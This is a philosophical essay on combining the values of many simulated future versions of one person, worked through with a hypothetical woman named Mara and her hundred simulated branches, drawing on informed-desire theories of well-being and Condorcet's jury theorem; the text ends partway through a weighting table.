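# Combining the Values of Many Simulated Versions of One Person's Life

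## Why simulated lives of one person disagree, and the example used throughout

Value extrapolation is the attempt to work out what a person would value if she had more information, more time for reflection or more experience of life. Philosophers have discussed versions of it since the nineteenth century, mostly within the theory of well-being, which concerns what makes a life go well for the person living it. In a more recent variant, still a thought experiment, a computer runs a complete simulation of the person forward many times from her present state. Small accidents send the runs in different directions, and each run ends with someone who has lived for decades and formed a view of what matters. These later people could advise the original person, but they may well value different things from one another, and she has only one life in which to follow their advice.

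### A better informed self as adviser

On the simplest theory, a person's good is whatever she wants. This theory has difficulty because people can be wrong about what the things they want are like. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman desperate to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. The marriage would fail, so getting what she wants would do her no good.

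Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* (1874) deals with such cases by moving from actual to hypothetical desire. A man drinks champagne that he knows will disagree with him. He foresees the bad effects but does not feel them in advance, so the forecast affects his desire too little. Sidgwick first considered what the man would want if he could perfectly forecast, emotionally as well as intellectually, what having the thing would be like. He did not treat a lack of later regret as proof that the man had chosen well, because some conduct changes a person's desires for the worse, and someone may live until death as a contented pig when he might have been something better. On Sidgwick's account, a man's good on the whole is therefore what he would desire at the moment of choice if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and fully realised them in imagination. Sidgwick found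 it somewhat paradoxical to claim that people ordinarily mean anything so elaborate by "good on the whole", but he accepted this as an intelligible reading of the phrase.

Later writers kept the hypothetical form and changed the conditions. As Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88 recount in an essay for the web forum LessWrong, John Rawls proposed in 1971 that a person's good is the plan she would choose after careful reflection, knowing the facts that bear on each plan and having considered how living it out would feel. Rawls called the capacity for this kind of reflection "deliberative rationality". According to *Deliberative rationality* (2015), a reference entry on his theory, people use this capacity for choices that the explicit principles of rational choice leave open. Large decisions about how to live are often of that kind. For example, two careers can both be sensible means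 to sensible ends, with no principle of efficiency that favors one over the other.

In 1986 Peter Railton revised this approach by defining a person's good as what that person would "want himself to want" if he contemplated his actual situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. This avoids a problem with copying the informed person's own desires, which would give the ordinary person bad guidance. For example, someone who wants to see a film has reason to look up the session times, but a fully informed version of her already knows them and has no wish to look them up. On Railton's definition, the informed self is an adviser who keeps the ordinary person's circumstances in view, so Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls views of this family Ideal Advisor theories.

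Part of their appeal is that the adviser is still, in some sense, oneself. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds it attractive to think that a person's good depends on something in her. Loeb warns that she might otherwise be alienated from her own good. If it need have no connection with what moves her, why should she take an interest in it?

### Values that seem to need living through

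Each of these definitions includes more than knowledge of facts. Sidgwick wanted an emotional forecast, Rawls wanted a review of what each plan would be like, and Railton wanted vividness. This extra element is easy to supply for small matters. In another of Sobel's cases, a person who would love pineapple can find out by eating a slice. Raising a child or belonging to a religious order for forty years is harder to sample, and a person may imagine it poorly beforehand without being able to tell.

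Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the whole approach is unworkable. As Muehlhauser and crazy88 summarize it, his case rests on the claims that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. If both are true, an adviser who judges from outside can't evaluate some of the lives, and one who lives them in sequence may be biased by the earlier lives when she experiences the later ones. Sobel thinks the most plausible remedy is amnesia, where the adviser lives one life, loses all memory of it, lives the next, and recovers every memory at once at the end.

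Sobel thought this fails too. Suddenly remembering a life, with a perspective shaped by memories of many others, may be quite unlike having lived it, so the adviser could misjudge the lives she has been through. She might also go mad. One can stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps any adviser similar enough to the original person to speak for her would go mad from the process, in which case no suitable adviser exists.

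Rosati reached a similar doubt by a different argument. People tend to think they could judge their options well if they had enough information about all of them at once, in a bird's-eye view of their possible lives. She questions whether one person could occupy that view, and one of her examples is the choice between a secular and a religious life. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains the difficulty by comparing the choice of a life with the choice of an ice cream flavor. Eating licorice rather than peach makes no difference to a person's later tastes. But someone who decides whether to be attentive to other people's feelings or stubbornly blind to them is also deciding which of her own sensitivities will grow and which will wither. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to adapt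 so completely to each that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

Rosati also doubts that the advice would matter to the person receiving it. For example, the adviser of a tactless woman must have empathy to grasp how much she hurts her friends. If the woman lacks empathy, she may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want for her.

These arguments prove less than Sobel's word "unworkable" suggests. Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine an ideal adviser leads to vexing problems, not that such an adviser is impossible. He also points out that her target is an adviser who knows everything about the options. Her arguments might not apply to an adviser who knew everything the person herself is capable of knowing, but no more. The forum writer gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs Sobel's argument premise by premise and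 finds that it depends on requiring the adviser never to err. Without that requirement, an adviser can have incomplete information or make slightly inconsistent judgements without creating a problem. Of the replies that gwern collects, a thesis by Anton Tupa goes furthest. Tupa holds that a judge could assess a life without adopting its viewpoint, because knowing what something is like is not evaluative in any important sense.

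If Tupa is right, a good enough description would serve as well as a simulated life, and most of the reason for simulating whole lives disappears. But his claim seems doubtful for experiences that change the person who judges. A reader can learn from an accurate account of monastic life exactly what the monks feel at prayer and remain as indifferent to it as before, while a year in the monastery might have changed her mind. Sobel, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, makes the related point that the limitations full information would remove help shape our capacity to value things as we do. The dispute continues, and Fumagalli (2025) argues in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that the informed versions of the theory are more plausible than their critics maintain.

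Separate simulations avoid much of this problem. Nobody has to live two lives, so nobody needs amnesia, and no single mind has to appreciate both faith and unbelief from the inside. Each simulated person is an ordinary human being with the experience of one life, which is close to the modest standard that Norlin thought Rosati might accept. Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest that these versions of a person could vote and trade with one another in a kind of parliament. They acknowledge that none of the simulated people has the experience to compare her life with all the others, so each may overrate or underrate parts of it. They also concede that another of Sobel's worries probably remains. An adviser used to a much richer existence might see the original person's life as someone sees her own life after a severe brain injury, and judge it not worth having because of the contrast, not because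 the life is bad.

### Path dependence

The greater problem with using many simulated lives is that they end up with different values, and more information need not prevent this. Suppose a newly qualified nurse has two six-month placements, one in a hospice and one in an emergency department, and a clerk decides the order. If the hospice comes first, she learns to sit with dying people and let a conversation take an hour, and then finds the emergency department hurried and rather callous. If the emergency department comes first, she learns to love speed and the competence of a good team under pressure, and the hospice then strikes her as slow, a place where nobody gets better. Either way, by the end of the year she has done the same two placements and knows much the same facts about both kinds of work. Yet the two versions of her want different careers, and neither has made a mistake that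 the other could point out.

This is path dependence, which means that the end point varies with the order or the accidents of the experiences that led to it. It differs from disagreement over facts. If one version of the nurse had never heard about the hospice's staff shortages, sharing that information might resolve the disagreement. Here sharing information doesn't help, because both versions know the same facts and weigh them differently.

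Longer experience may remove such differences. Perhaps after twenty years both nurses hold the same view of a good working life, and the clerk's rota no longer matters. We can't tell how often that happens by reasoning alone. There is at least some reason to doubt that it happens with whole lives. Each nurse gets both placements, but an early turn in a life affects which later experiences a person has at all, including whom she marries, where she lives and which books her friends recommend.

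### Too many voices

Sobel had already described the resulting problem for a single life. A person's evaluative outlook changes as she ages, so the outlook of her ideal adviser changes with it. She therefore has a series of advisers, one for each moment, and some of them give conflicting advice. This is the "too many voices" objection. crazy88 and Muehlhauser find a difficulty with each of the obvious replies. Picking the adviser from one particular moment looks ad hoc. The claim that all the advisers would share one outlook is substantive and needs a defense. Combining their views requires an account of how to trade off one adviser's preferences against another's.

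Sobel's voices are spread over time, whereas the simulated lives lie side by side, but the objection still applies and is if anything stronger. Every run adds a voice, and idealisation may well generate more selves than anyone could take advice from. Run 37 has no better claim to speak for the person than run 38, and the nurse's case is a reason not to assume that all the runs agree. The remaining option is to combine their values, which raises the question of how to compare one person's numbers with another's, known as the problem of interpersonal comparison. If Ann scores a holiday at 8 and Ben scores it at 5, Ann would not necessarily enjoy it more, since they may be using their scales differently. Rosati cites Allan Gibbard's defence of an older view, which Gibbard finds in Sidgwick among others, that the difficulty arises just as much within one person, since two later selves who share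 a childhood may still use their scales differently.

### Terms, and Mara's hundred branches

A *branch* is one simulated run of a person's life, starting from her present state. The *branch self* is the person at the end of one branch, and the *present self* is the actual person now, for whom the guidance is meant. crazy88 and Muehlhauser distinguish an idealised agent, who has perfections such as complete knowledge, from an extrapolated agent, who is what the original person would become through certain changes or experiences. Branch selves are extrapolated agents, so they need not be especially wise, and some may be worse judges than the present self.

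The input from each branch is its *report*, which could be a bare ranking of the present self's options or a set of scores. Scores carry more information when they come from a *utility function*, a rule that gives each option a number such that the branch self prefers options with higher numbers and, among gambles, prefers the one with the higher probability-weighted average. Suppose a branch self scores three options at 10, 6 and 0. She is then indifferent between getting the middle option for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, because 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The zero and unit of her scale are arbitrary. Multiplying all her scores by ten, for example, would not change her preferences. More generally, if *u* is a utility function for her, so is *a* × *u* + *b* for any positive number *a* and any number *b*.

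A *weight* is the share of influence that a branch, or a group of similar branches, has on the result. With a hundred branches and equal weights, each branch has a weight of 0.01 and a group of forty has 0.40. The *default* is what happens if the combining rule authorises no change.

Mara is thirty and has four options. She could take up relief work abroad (A), move back to her home town and raise a family (B), enter a contemplative religious order (C), or carry on with her present life (D), which is the default. A simulation runs her life forward a hundred times. In one branch a parent's illness brings her home for a year at thirty-one, while in another the parent recovers in a week and she spends that year elsewhere. Mara ends up devoted to service in forty branches, to home and family in thirty-five, and to religion in twenty-five. These three groups are named for what the branch selves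 value at the end, regardless of how they came to value it. For simplicity, all the branch selves in a group give the same scores to the four options Mara has at thirty.

| What the branch selves value | Branches | A: relief work abroad | B: home and family | C: contemplative order | D: present life (default) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 40 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Home | 35 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
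| Religion | 25 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 30 |

The service group ranks relief work first, and every other group ranks it last. The religious group ranks the contemplative order first, and the service group ranks it last. No group ranks Mara's present life first or last.

The religious branch selves also use a wider scale, from 0 to 100, while the other groups stop at 10. They may care about the contemplative life far more intensely than the service group cares about relief work, or they may care roughly as much but use smaller units. They would make the same choices in either case, including among gambles, so Mara cannot tell from the scores alone which is true.

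Several rules for combining these reports look reasonable on their own, but they give Mara different answers when applied to the same hundred branches and the same twelve scores.

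## First decision: are the branches evidence about her values, or do they settle them?

Before Mara combines the hundred reports, she needs to know whether they are evidence about her values or settle what her values are. On the *evidence reading*, there is already a fact about which option is best by her own values, and each branch is a fallible measurement of that fact. No option comes first in more than forty of the hundred branches, so if one option is best by her values, at least sixty branches are wrong. On the *claims reading*, there is no fact about Mara's values beyond what the branch selves come to value, so each branch self has a claim on the result and none is wrong.

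The difference is like the one between asking a hundred people how far it is to Leeds and asking them where they want to go on holiday. They could vote on either question, but only their answer about the distance could be wrong.

### Finding out what she values, or defining it

Muehlhauser and crazy88 draw a related distinction between an Ideal Advisor theory and a one-person version of "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. They call the Ideal Advisor theory metaphysical because it defines what it is for something to be of value to a person, and the one-person version epistemic because it aims to find out, with reasonable but imperfect accuracy, what is of value to someone.

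Some objections are therefore more serious if the branch selves define Mara's good than if they only provide evidence about it. If they define it, their mistaken judgments about lives they have not led become part of her good, which is hard to accept. Evidence can still be useful with some mistakes of this kind, as a medical test can.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 also hold that a definition has to give an unambiguous and plausible answer in every case. One reader disputed this in a comment under their essay, arguing that a metaphysical theory should be no more precise than its subject matter. For example, a theory that gave an exact answer to whether any pile of sand was a heap would be suspicious for that reason. The reader would be a little surprised, but not shocked, to learn that personal value is precise.

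This reply helps the claims reading, which faces the objection that if the branch selves settle what Mara values, and they disagree, then the account gives no answer and must be false. A defender can now say that there may be no precise answer to give. But Mara still has to choose how to live, whereas nobody has to classify a middling pile of sand. If she does nothing, she gets her present life, which no branch ranks first. She still needs a rule for choosing where her values are vague, and a vague account of value doesn't supply one.

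### Would fully rational people agree?

The evidence reading would have strong support if careful reflection led everyone to the same values. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires, whatever they had wanted at the start. A person is fully rational, in his sense, if she has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly, which includes making her desires more coherent and unified. If Smith was right, disagreement among Mara's branches would show that some of them had more reflecting to do, and each branch's values would be evidence about the values they would all eventually reach.

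Smith allowed for differences in taste. He treated his own preference for beer over wine as part of his circumstances, so he could agree that someone who preferred wine had reason to visit a bar with good wine. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, replies that this works for tastes but not for ideals, a distinction he takes from Gibbard. Someone who dislikes spinach is willing to eat it if she comes to like it, but someone who opposes cruelty wants not to be cruel even if she comes to want to be. For full convergence, people would have to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and share all their ideals. Mara's three groups seem to disagree in ideals. A religious branch self, for example, probably doesn't think that Mara should enter the order only if she feels like it.

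Sobel also warns that agreement is easy to find if one describes it in general enough terms. Two people may both want to listen to music but want different albums. All hundred of Mara's branch selves presumably want her to live a good life, but this doesn't help her choose among four options.

As evidence for convergence, Smith pointed out that moral argument tends to produce agreement and that some entrenched disagreements have disappeared. Sobel thinks this is the wrong kind of evidence, because much past agreement depended on factual mistakes, on a shared upbringing and moral vocabulary, or on listeners who were in no position to object. He asks for cases in which facts and good reasoning led people from radically different cultures to agree.

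Hubin (1999) argues in *Converging on values* that even one person's starting desires could develop into two different sets of desires through true information and correct deliberation alone, with no error in either. He calls this the underdetermination thesis. If it holds for Mara, there is no fact in advance about what her ideally rational self would want. The nurse whose career preference depended on the order of her placements may be an example. Hubin adds that reflection could widen disagreements between people. Two people who differ slightly over how steeply income tax should rise might learn the facts, think carefully, and end up as a radical egalitarian and a defender of laissez-faire.

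A simulation could test convergence for Mara alone. Someone could correct any factual errors in a service branch and a religious branch, then run both for another twenty years. If their values still differed and neither branch self could identify a mistake in the other, that would count against convergence. If their values came to match, Smith's original thesis would gain little support. Hubin points out that agreement among human beings may come from human nature and not from reason, and Mara's branches share much more than human nature. Smith needed all possible rational beings to agree because he wanted to rule out moral relativism. Mara only wants to know what she would come to value, so this limitation wouldn't matter much to her.

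In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls his earlier argument a failure and explains why with two imaginary philosophers, a utilitarian and a contractualist. Both reason excellently, yet each considers and rejects the other's premises. To say which of them is the ideal reasoner, Smith would already have to know which desires ideal reasoners share, which is what he was trying to establish. He now argues from the nature of agency for a narrower convergence. Ideal agents would all want everyone to be able to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and would all want not to interfere with anyone doing so. Beyond this, Smith thinks he was wrong to require agreement, and he accepts that ideal agents may choose very different lives.

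Mara's choice is mostly the kind on which Smith no longer expects agreement. The shared reason to help others may somewhat favor relief work, but he concedes that its weight is vague, and she could lead any of the four lives without interfering with anyone. The evidence reading might still be true, because there could be a fact about what is good for her even if her best-informed selves disagree about it. Anyone who believes this needs a reason other than agreement to treat the branches as evidence about that fact.

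### What a majority is worth as evidence

In the comments on the essay by Muehlhauser and crazy88, Yudkowsky answered the "too many voices" objection by saying that there is no such thing as too many voices, only the number that the available hardware can model. This attitude is natural if the branches are evidence about her values, and a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 gives it some mathematical support.

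The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes Condorcet's theorem, which concerns a choice between two alternatives, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, that *p* is greater than one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises towards 1 as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties). For *n* voters, this probability is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of picking *k* voters out of *n*. With 101 independent branches that are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each were right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 2 per cent of the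 time, so a majority vote helps only if the branches are better than chance.

For a given *p*, the probability that the majority is right depends only on its margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives this probability as 1/(1 + (*q*/*p*)^*d*), where *q* is 1 − *p* and *d* is the margin in votes. Suppose the question is whether relief work would be better for Mara than her present life. The forty service branches answer yes and the other sixty answer no, a margin of 20. If *p* is 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.9997. One more branch on the losing side would reduce this to 0.9995.

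### Errors that the branches share

Such confidence is hard to believe, mainly because it assumes that the branches' errors are independent. Mara's branches run separately, so no branch self can influence another. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring independence from a lack of influence, because common causes also produce correlations. Every branch starts with the same childhood and temperament and depends on the same simulator. If the simulator makes monasteries friendlier than they are, it will mislead every branch self who enters one.

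Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a shared simulator error makes every branch wrong, and that otherwise each branch is independently right 75 per cent of the time. A single branch is still right 60 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6), but the majority of a large group is right much less often than it was when the branches were fully independent.

| Number of branches | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, possible shared error |
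|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 77% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |
| Without limit | approaches 100% | approaches 80% |

Adding branches corrects the errors of individual branches but not errors in the simulator. With a hundred branches, accuracy is already almost exactly 80 per cent. *Jury Theorems* gives the general result that a very large group is right about as often as the circumstances its members share are not misleading.

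*Odds Law* (2026) proves that a shared error puts a ceiling on the majority's accuracy exactly when it can push the whole group below chance. If the simulator's fault merely reduced each branch's accuracy from 75 to 55 per cent, the majority would still approach certainty as branches were added, though more slowly. More runs can therefore correct for noise in the simulator but may not correct for bias.

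Such correlations can be large in practice. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses correlations measured between AI models from different families. If each model is right 80 per cent of the time, most of these correlations imply that a majority vote would still be wrong about 4 to 18 per cent of the time, even with an unlimited number of models.

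On the evidence reading, Mara would often do better to pay for a second and third simulator than for another thousand runs of the first. If three simulators each had an independent 20 per cent chance of misleading all their branches, she could take the majority verdict from each and follow the one that at least two simulators shared. With many branches in each, she would be right about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent using one simulator. Groups of branches that tended to err in opposite directions would help even more. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits Ladha with showing in 1992 that such negative dependence can improve a majority even when some of the voters are poorly informed.

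### Counting heads because it is fair

These percentages mean nothing on the claims reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a jury theorem needs a correct answer that doesn't depend on who votes or on the voting rule. If the branch selves settle what Mara values, no such answer exists, so they can't be right about it 60 per cent of the time. She may still count their votes, but she has to defend this as a fair way to treat their claims.

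Hubin compares correct deliberation with what Rawls called pure procedural justice, where an outcome is right only because the procedure that led to it was right. For example, if two people have equal claims to the last seat on a bus and toss a coin for it, the loser can't complain that the result was wrong. Similarly, Mara could say that all the branches started from her present state and none has a better claim to speak for her, so each should have an equal say.

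This is a reasonable argument for equal weights, but it doesn't justify majority rule. Drawing one branch at random would also give each an equal say, with a 40 per cent chance of choosing relief work. It is also unclear why the branch selves have claims at all, since most of them belong to lives that Mara will never lead. I think the most plausible answer is that each outlook is one her values could honestly become, and so is part of her good, whether or not she owes the branch selves anything.

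Sampling error is possible even here. Suppose Mara's good depends on how all the lives open to her would divide, and the hundred branches are a random sample of those lives. As with people answering an opinion poll, each branch self isn't mistaken about her own view, but the sample may still misrepresent the population. The service group leads the home group by 5 percentage points, and the standard error of that lead is almost 9 points, so another hundred runs could easily put home and family ahead.

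Compromise can be sensible on either reading, but for different reasons. Frank Jackson describes a doctor choosing among three drugs. One would very probably cure her patient in part. Of the other two, one would cure him completely and one would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. Jackson thinks she ought to give the partial cure, even though she knows it isn't the best drug. On the evidence reading, Mara might likewise choose a middling option to hedge against being wrong about her values. On the claims reading, she would choose it to give something to more of the branch selves, and she would still have that reason if she were certain of every relevant fact.

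### A test: one more branch that disagrees

People who run such simulations may not know whether they treat the branches as evidence about Mara's values or as settling them. They can find out by asking what they would do with one more branch that disagrees. Suppose run 101 ends with a woman who ranks Mara's present life first, which none of the other hundred does. Someone who treats the branches as evidence will see her ranking as noise, check the run for a fault and, finding none, barely change the estimate. Someone who thinks the branches settle Mara's values will treat the ranking as a new claim, give it the same weight as each of the others, and not think that a hundred contrary reports show the woman to be mistaken.

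The answer may depend on the kind of disagreement. If run 101 prefers the present life because she believes relief agencies no longer take recruits over thirty, she is wrong about a fact, and Mara can correct her. If she knows everything the others know and simply cares more about old friends and a familiar street, it is hard to say what she has got wrong. Yudkowsky raises a harder case in his comment on the essay by Muehlhauser and crazy88. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want this to count as a reason to give him heroin. The addict may know all the facts about the drug, so anyone who holds the claims reading and wants to exclude him needs a reason other than factual error.

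## Choosing which branches count, how much, and what they report

One of Mara's branches might end in addiction, and her self in that branch would rank heroin above all four of her options. Mara could exclude that branch or give it little weight. She could also change what she asks that self to report, so that a craving no longer counts as a recommendation. She makes these decisions before she applies any rule for combining the reports, and they can affect the answer as much as the rule does.

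### Values, verdicts and advice

A branch self could report her final values, meaning what she cares about for its own sake and how much. Someone else would then work out what those values imply for Mara's four options. She could instead give a verdict on the options directly, like the scores in Mara's table. Or she could give advice that takes Mara's circumstances into account and need not keep to the four options.

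It is easier to correct for a branch self's false beliefs when she reports her values than when she reports only a verdict. Suppose the self in the home branch scores relief work at 0 partly because she believes that relief workers hardly ever see their families. If she reports only the 0, nobody can tell how much of it comes from that belief. But if she reports her concern for her family, someone who knows how much home leave the agencies give can work out a better score. In his comment on the essay by Muehlhauser and crazy88, Yudkowsky describes this procedure, which is to separate a person's basic values from her beliefs, replace the beliefs with more accurate ones, and run the decision again. He also warns that a realistic model of human decisions would be very messy, which makes it hard to extract consistent values from it. A report of final values may therefore depend heavily on who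 extracted it.

Advice is closest to Railton's idea of what an informed self would want the ordinary self to want. A seventy-year-old branch self with bad knees may want a flat without stairs, but she wouldn't advise thirty-year-old Mara to move out of her third-floor flat. She might suggest a month in the order's guest house before any decision. Such advice may be the most useful thing a branch can offer, but it is hard to combine, because "stay for a month first" and "ring your sister more often" can't be averaged.

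The branches' rankings can also depend on how the question is worded. Sobel notes that theories of well-being have usually allowed some informed desires to be unconnected to the person's own good, since people can knowingly sacrifice themselves, and that philosophers have struggled to say which desires these are. A service branch self may want Mara to do relief work to help people without clean water, while thinking that Mara would be better off at home. She ranks relief work first if asked what Mara should do, but might rank home and family first if asked what would be best for Mara. If the whole service group did the same, seventy-five branches would agree on home and family. Mara has to put the same question to every branch, whichever one she chooses.

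### No branch self has lived two of the lives

John Stuart Mill proposed that if someone fully acquainted with two goods prefers one for its own sake, apart from moral considerations, then that one does more for her well-being. Sobel treats this test as an ancestor of the full-information theories. Most of Mara's branch selves would not qualify as judges under it. A woman who spent thirty years in relief work knows that life from experience, but her 0 for the contemplative order is based on hearsay and perhaps a weekend visit.

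In the amnesia model that Sobel considered, a judge would live all four of Mara's lives, forgetting each before starting the next, and would then be qualified to compare them. The judge that gwern's *Against utilitarianism* calls a serial agent would remember her earlier lives. If she remembered forty years in a convent, she would not raise her first child as an ordinary mother would, so she would never find out what the ordinary life is like.

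As before, the difficulty comes when the memories return. If she no longer believes, remembering that prayer once consoled her is very different from being consoled. Sobel also worries that the process might drive her mad. To gwern this is obvious anthropomorphism, because an ideal judge need not have human weaknesses, but that reply works only if the judge need not closely resemble Mara.

Stephen Campbell's thesis, which gwern also summarises, offers one way to make the comparison more manageable. A judge compares lives two at a time and awards points, so that ties and circular preferences do not prevent a ranking. Campbell accepts that the ranking may be accurate without being perfectly precise. Mara's four options would need six comparisons, and a hundred whole lives would need 4,950. But each comparison still needs someone who can assess both lives, and separate branches have no such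 person.

Some branches may partly fill this gap. In one, Mara might leave the order at fifty and marry a widower with young children. She would then have lived two of the lives, though the first would have affected how she experienced the second. Sobel describes how a careful ice cream tasting handles the same problem: people cleanse their palates between flavours and taste them in different orders. Nobody can remove the effects of twenty years in a convent, but the people running the simulation could vary which life comes first by adding branches in which Mara raises a family and then enters the order as a widow. If the versions of Mara who lived both lives preferred the same one regardless of which came first, their agreement would be worth more than many reports from versions who knew only one. If each preferred whichever life came second, the preference would probably be an effect of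 the sequence.

### "Better off dead"

As Sobel feared, a branch self used to a much richer life might think Mara better off dead merely because her life is so much poorer than its own. Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that this judgment is not always wrong, since death may sometimes be good for a person.

Part of this problem disappears if branch selves score only the options Mara has. Suppose a religious branch self finds all four so dismal that she subtracts 200 from every score, turning 0, 20, 100 and 30 into −200, −180, −100 and −170. This changes neither her ranking nor her choices among gambles. Her contempt would matter only if death were on the list as a fifth option. Contempt is harder to remove when it is uneven. For example, after decades of silence, she might find the noise of a family unbearable and mark down one option much more than the others.

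Yudkowsky suggests that the objection arises from a human habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses from one's current position, with losses typically weighing 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains. For example, someone might be offered an even chance of ending up 10 points better off or 6 points worse off. If gains and losses count equally, the gamble is worth accepting, since 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. If losses count double, it is worth refusing, since 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1. A branch self who lives far better than Mara would see losses where Mara sees gains, so they could disagree about a gamble while agreeing about how good each outcome is. Yudkowsky would convert such judgements into assessments of the outcomes themselves before using them. That seems right, although whoever converts them has to decide how much of a branch self's dislike comes from her current position.

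### When a desire is not a reason

Yudkowsky's heroin case is an objection to copying a branch self's desires at full strength. Suppose a 101st branch ends in addiction, and its branch self scores heroin at 1,000 and everything else at 0, while the other hundred all score heroin at 0. In a plain average of the raw scores, heroin gets 9.9 and relief work gets 4.0, although forty branch selves rank relief work first and only one wants heroin. Rescaling the scores would give the addict the same influence as any other branch self. But Yudkowsky's objection would still apply, because he doesn't think the craving is even a small reason to give anyone heroin.

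He prefers to use the person's current values to judge the experiences she might have, including acquiring new desires and satisfying them. Mara would treat the addicted branch as a forecast that if she took heroin, she would come to want it above everything else. By her present values, this is a strong reason not to start.

This lets present Mara treat the addict as a warning, but she could treat the nun the same way. If she has no wish to pray, she could take all twenty-five religious branches as warnings about what a convent does to people. She could then use the simulation to correct her beliefs about what would happen to her, but never to discover that she cares about the wrong things. If she wants to learn that too, she needs a way to distinguish the nun from the addict that doesn't depend on which of them she already agrees with.

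### Which branches to admit

Muehlhauser and crazy88 warn that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, picking branches at random could produce "a vote by the mad". If 60 per cent of Mara's possible lives ended in psychosis, a random panel of nine branch selves would have a psychotic majority about 73 per cent of the time. The obvious remedy is to admit only sane branches, but then someone has to decide whether a woman who hears God speak to her at prayer is ill, and calling her ill could exclude several of the religious branches.

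Sane branch selves raise a similar problem, because it can be hard to tell whether someone has gained an insight or had her mind tampered with. Suppose the same preacher converted twenty of the religious branch selves, as he does nearly everyone who hears him. He tells no lies and uses no drugs. After the sermon they say he opened their eyes, but Mara, who hasn't heard him, thinks it sounds like hypnosis.

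One possible test is whether the method would have worked with any message. If the preacher could have won the same people over to astrology, Mara can learn little about religion from their conversion. But many respectable attachments also fail this test. Mara's selves in the home branches love the town where she grew up, and they would probably have loved another town if she had grown up there. With each branch's scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, home and family averages 0.64 across all hundred branches and relief work averages 0.40. If the test removed the thirty-five home branches, relief work would average 0.62 and home and family 0.45, so a rule meant to exclude manipulation would have sent Mara abroad.

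Asking whether the branch self approves of how she changed doesn't help much either. Converts nearly always approve of their conversion, and so would a victim of thorough brainwashing. Present Mara could decide which kinds of change she trusts, but she may reject a good change because she dislikes where it leads, or approve one that keeps her ignorant. If she asks what she would approve with better information, she needs branches to find out, and someone must first choose which branches to use.

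The claims reading may not allow any filter. David Enoch, whose argument Sobel sets out in order to answer it, compares idealisation to charging a watch's battery. Charging can make the watch more accurate only because the right time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if the branch selves settle what Mara values, there seems to be no independent truth that a filter could help them track.

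Sobel replies that even if only a person's desires determine her good, better information still matters because it lets her desires respond to the option as it really is. This justifies correcting or excluding a branch in which the simulator misrepresented convent life, but not excluding an addict who knows exactly what heroin is like. Mara can still exclude the addict on the ground that she rejects values produced by addiction. Most people would agree with her, but that is a judgement about values, and she should say so rather than call it quality control. She should also work out the answer with and without each filter to see which of her judgements the result depends on.

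### How much weight each branch gets

Once Mara has decided which branches to admit, she might give each the same weight, but the result would then depend on how many times someone ran each kind of life. Suppose the operators find the convent lives interesting and run fifty more of them, all ending in religion. There are now 40 service branches, 35 home branches and 75 religious ones. On the same 0-to-1 scale, home and family falls from 0.64 to 0.49, while the contemplative order rises from 0.36 to 0.57 and wins. Thirty-six extra runs would have been enough to change the winner. Nobody's values have changed, and Mara is no more likely to become religious than before.

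One remedy is to weight each group by its probability in Mara's real future. If the original hundred runs were a random sample, the religious share is about 25 per cent, however many convent lives the operators add later. Each of the 75 religious branches gets a weight of 0.25/75, or about 0.0033, while each service branch keeps 0.40/40, or 0.01. Home and family returns to 0.64. Mara can still learn a good deal about convents from the extra runs, but they no longer inflate the religious vote.

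These probabilities depend on what Mara does. Perhaps a quarter of her futures end in religion if nobody advises her, but four in five do if she enters the order. If she used probabilities that assumed she would take the advice, an option could come out ahead because choosing it makes future selves who favor it more likely. She avoids this by using the probabilities from before any advice. It still isn't clear why a likely outlook should count for more than an unlikely one. On the evidence reading, she might learn more from a rare branch self who had thought unusually hard than from a common one who had drifted into her views.

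Mara could instead give equal weight to each cluster of similar branches, however many runs it contains. Service, home and religion would then each get a third of the weight, and fifty extra convent lives would make no difference. Home and family would win by 0.60 to 0.43. But the result depends on how the clusters are drawn. If the operators count Catholic and Buddhist contemplatives separately, religion has two of the four clusters and the order wins by 0.58 to 0.50, even though every religious branch self still gives the same scores.

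| Weighting | Service | Home | Religion | A: relief work | B: home and family | C: order | D: present life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per branch, original hundred | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0.40 | **0.64** | 0.36 | 0.41 |
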